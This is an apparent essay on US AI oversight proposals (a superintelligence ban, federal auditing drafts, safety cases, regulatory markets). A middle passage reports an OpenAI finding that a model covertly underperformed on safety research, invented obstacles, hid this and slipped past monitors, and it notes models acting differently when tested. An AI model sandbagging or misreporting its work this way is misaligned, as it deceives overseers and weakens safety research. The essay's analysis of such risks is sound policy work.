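A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would bar anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Other advanced development would pause until the new regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

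This is the strongest power to stop AI developers in any of the three plans, but the pause ends when the department is ready, even if nobody has learned how to show that a model is safe. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary who wrote lenient rules quickly.

The sponsors introduced the bill in September. By November Casar was also calling for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, and described it as a priority for the next Congress.

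### Licensed auditors and a suspension of state laws

The third plan is the draft federal override that threatens California's bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June as a discussion draft, a text for comment that they had not yet introduced as a bill. It also covers subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

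CAISI, the federal testing center, would become permanent and oversee frontier developers. Large developers would write safety plans, publish their risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether the developers were following their plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Outside evaluators get much less access now. The weakness is that each company would hire its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did.

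Broadband Breakfast puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts it at $1 million per violation. Under the first figure, a year-long violation could bring a penalty of up to $365 million.

The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, though states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would face better audits than SB 53 requires, but California probably could not use the emergency orders in AB 1.

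In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's Commerce Department provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Trahan's office, says a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the incident reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also from her office, says audits would be yearly instead of twice a year, but the audit reports would go to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General, and the public would get a redacted version.

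The revision also shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. This would fix the fault that kept the Hugging Face attack out of SB 53. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the audit industry remains independent of AI developers. The analysis concludes that the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events.

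### The missing standard

All three plans assume that somebody can say what a safe model is. The most difficult objection to a strong office denies this:

1. An office can enforce only a standard that someone can state and check.
2. No reliable test yet shows that a powerful model is safe.
3. So a developer could comply fully with everything the office enforces, and its model could still be dangerous.

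More inspectors or larger fines would not answer this objection, because they would only make companies meet a standard that was not good enough.

Testing can show that a model is dangerous far more easily than it can show that a model is safe. If a model completes *n* independent test tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a bound found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million tasks therefore takes around three million flawless tests. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 100 serious failures daily.

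Even that calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) reports that staff noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks. It did worse when the instructions presented the work as safety research than when they presented it as research on making models more capable. The model did not disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors seldom detected it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no such gap.

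The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model wanted to cause harm, but much better evidence that monitoring can fail. An office that required every developer to monitor its models' work would have found OpenAI in compliance while its monitoring was failing. The finding also matters because developers increasingly use models for safety research, including work that could produce better tests.

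On the other hand, OpenAI's staff did find the problem, by noticing something odd and designing a comparison that exposed it. The objection's second premise is true today, but an office with access to models could help make it false.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) addresses the missing standard by weighing the mitigation of catastrophic risk against a model's anticipated benefits. Governments judge medicines in a similar way, but a drug trial measures how often patients recover and how often they get worse. For a new AI model, both the benefits and the chance of catastrophe would be estimates, mostly from the company that wants to sell it.

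### Making the developer argue its case

An office could make each developer prove its own model safe, without setting a fixed standard, by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Each operator explains what could go wrong on its platform and why its precautions are good enough, and officials look for weak steps in the argument.

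Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments for an AI model into four kinds:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The developer's controls would prevent one even if the model tried.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- Other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge that the model is safe.

The first kind of argument gets harder to make as models get better at hacking and biology. The second relies on monitors, which mostly missed the poor work at OpenAI. The third requires a way to tell a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only during tests, and the fourth requires the same for the AI systems that give the advice.

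A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for it. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe anyway.

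Safety cases don't supply the missing standard, because an official still has to decide whether the argument is convincing. Their main advantage is that they make a developer wait when nobody knows whether its model is safe, whereas a law that lists required tests lets a developer that passes them go ahead with a model it does not understand. Requiring a convincing argument reverses the burden of proof that made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hesitate over Davis-Besse. An honest official might then have to refuse every model above some level of ability, and the requirement would work as a ban.

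### Regulating the work instead of the model

Officials can check whether a company is careless even if they can't judge whether its model is safe. They can find out whether a test environment can reach the internet, who can copy the model weights, whether anybody reads the monitoring alerts at night, and how long it takes to shut a model down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and international laws are already converging on rules about how developers work, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments.

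These rules would have helped in 2026, when OpenAI might have learned sooner, through better monitoring, that it had lost control of its agents. The government can require such monitoring without a theory of safe AI.

A company can follow rules about process and still get a bad result. Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, and MCAS still passed. A developer could isolate every test, read every alert and still train a model that did something none of its alerts covered. Process rules are therefore a good answer to careless accidents and theft, but a poor one to a model that deceives a careful developer, which is the danger that worries the people who make the objection most seriously.

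Under the Great American AI Act draft, auditors would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. A developer could pass that audit with a plan that commits it to little, so the plan itself also has to be strong.

### Forbidding what nobody can test

The remaining option is to ban the training of powerful models until a good test exists. A ban can be easier to enforce than supervision, because an inspector only has to find out whether a company is training such a model, while a supervisor has to judge whether it is doing so safely.

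That advantage disappears if the law badly defines what it bans. Sanders and Casar would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. They would also ban systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. To apply either definition, officials would need reliable tests of what a model can do. The first might cover models already on sale, an objection that Reason, a libertarian magazine, made in the title of its November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

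Computing power is easier to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, proposes forbidding training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. As with the small-model exemption in SB 27, better training methods would make any fixed limit less protective, so somebody would have to keep lowering it.

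If the feared models would have been safe, a ban does great harm by depriving people of whatever medicines, software and scientific results those models would have produced. It could also slow the search for a test, since some dangerous behavior may appear only in advanced models. Supporters can reply that researchers haven't finished studying existing models, and that a mistaken pause, unlike extinction, is reversible.

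The more serious problem is that if only American developers stopped, others could catch up, and the danger might arrive a little later in a country with weaker rules. The delay would still be useful if researchers used it well, and a government that has stopped its own companies can more credibly ask others to do the same. But without an agreement that each side can verify, a national ban would at most delay the danger. Even a ban would also need an office with inspectors and the power to shut down computers to enforce it.

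### How a strong office could do harm

An office with real power could also make AI more dangerous. Governments want things from AI besides safety, including military advantage, and elected officials tend to care more about results before the next election than about risks ten years away. An office that could demand any model and block any release might give the strongest models to the military first, or be lenient with a developer whose help the military wanted.

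The early history of nuclear power partly supports this worry. The Atomic Energy Commission made America's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In the 1950s it assured people living downwind of its Nevada bomb tests that they were not in danger, and in 1990 Congress apologized to those harmed. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because one agency could not credibly both promote and police an industry.

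The Schatz–Warner bill and the Great American AI Act draft both put oversight in the Commerce Department, which looks like a mistake because that department's job is to help American business. A separate department would avoid the conflict between overseeing business and promoting it, but the president could fire its secretary at will. Even an independent commission offers less protection from presidential control than it used to, now that President Trump has dismissed a nuclear commissioner.

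But leaving the office weak would not keep politics out of AI. In July 2026, the White House was deciding which companies could use new models even though no such office existed. A statute that set the grounds for a stop order, made officials publish their reasons and let a court review them would limit a president more than the present arrangement does. It would help only if Congress also restricted informal pressure, because otherwise a president could use both that pressure and stop orders.

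### Protection for the largest companies

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Later that year, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to build them. Established companies can also afford the lawyers and audits a license requires far more easily than startups can.

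Large developers can also try to write the standard. In October 2026 Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft of a bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 already uses much the same thresholds to define catastrophic risk. But under such a rule an official would have to predict a disaster before blocking a model, and the attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than that.

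The draft is some evidence against the idea that big developers want strict licensing to keep rivals out, because Anthropic was asking for only a narrow power to block. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Companies seem to want rules they find tolerable, which is a reason not to let them write the rules, but a poor reason to have no rules. A law can protect small competitors by applying only above a high level of spending or computing power, as most of these proposals do. But a startup that grows to the threshold suddenly faces the full cost, so duties that increase in stages would be better than a single threshold.

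### Delay without safety

Critics of licensing also point to medicine. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) studied a 1962 law that required American drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, and Peltzman found little evidence that the law had kept many ineffective ones off the market. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain in those years, so the law was probably not the only cause. But patients who die waiting for a good drug are much less visible than patients killed by a bad one, and they tend to get less attention from regulators.

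Whether a similar delay is worthwhile for AI depends on how well the review works. Suppose a three-month review of a new model costs its developer and users $10 billion in lost sales and benefits, and the accident it might prevent would do $1 trillion in damage. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than one percentage point. An effective review might easily do so. A review based on tests the model can recognize might hardly lower the chance, and the delay would still cost $10 billion.

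The lack of a standard is therefore a better argument against routine licensing than against emergency powers. An office needs a valid test to approve a hundred models a year sensibly, but it needs much less than that to suspend a model that has just broken into another company's computers.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, one of the advisers on California's November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date. They propose that the government decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check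 the regulators' results and could take away their licenses.

This would help with expertise, because private regulators could pay industry salaries and change their rules in weeks. The Great American AI Act draft includes a limited version of the idea. Its auditors would hold federal licenses and compete for customers, but they would mainly check whether developers follow their own plans.

The risk is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators closely. But the threat of losing a certificate did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. A government could assign regulators to developers, but then the regulators would no longer compete for customers. It might have them compete for its approval instead, by giving more work to those whose findings held up when somebody checked them.

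The government would also have to measure the outcome, which it can't do for catastrophes. Suppose officials will tolerate a yearly accident risk of 0.1% at each developer, and a bad private regulator lets it rise to 1% at the five developers it oversees. The chance that none of them has an accident in ten years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A good regulator that kept the risk at 0.1% at five developers would have a clean record 95% of the time. Officials would probably see two clean records and have no way to tell which regulator was ten times as dangerous.

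Regulatory markets look more promising for failures that happen often enough to measure, such as agents reaching the internet without permission or strangers taking over users' accounts. Private regulators could compete to reduce these failures, provided the government took its figures from the developers' logs rather than from the regulators it was judging.
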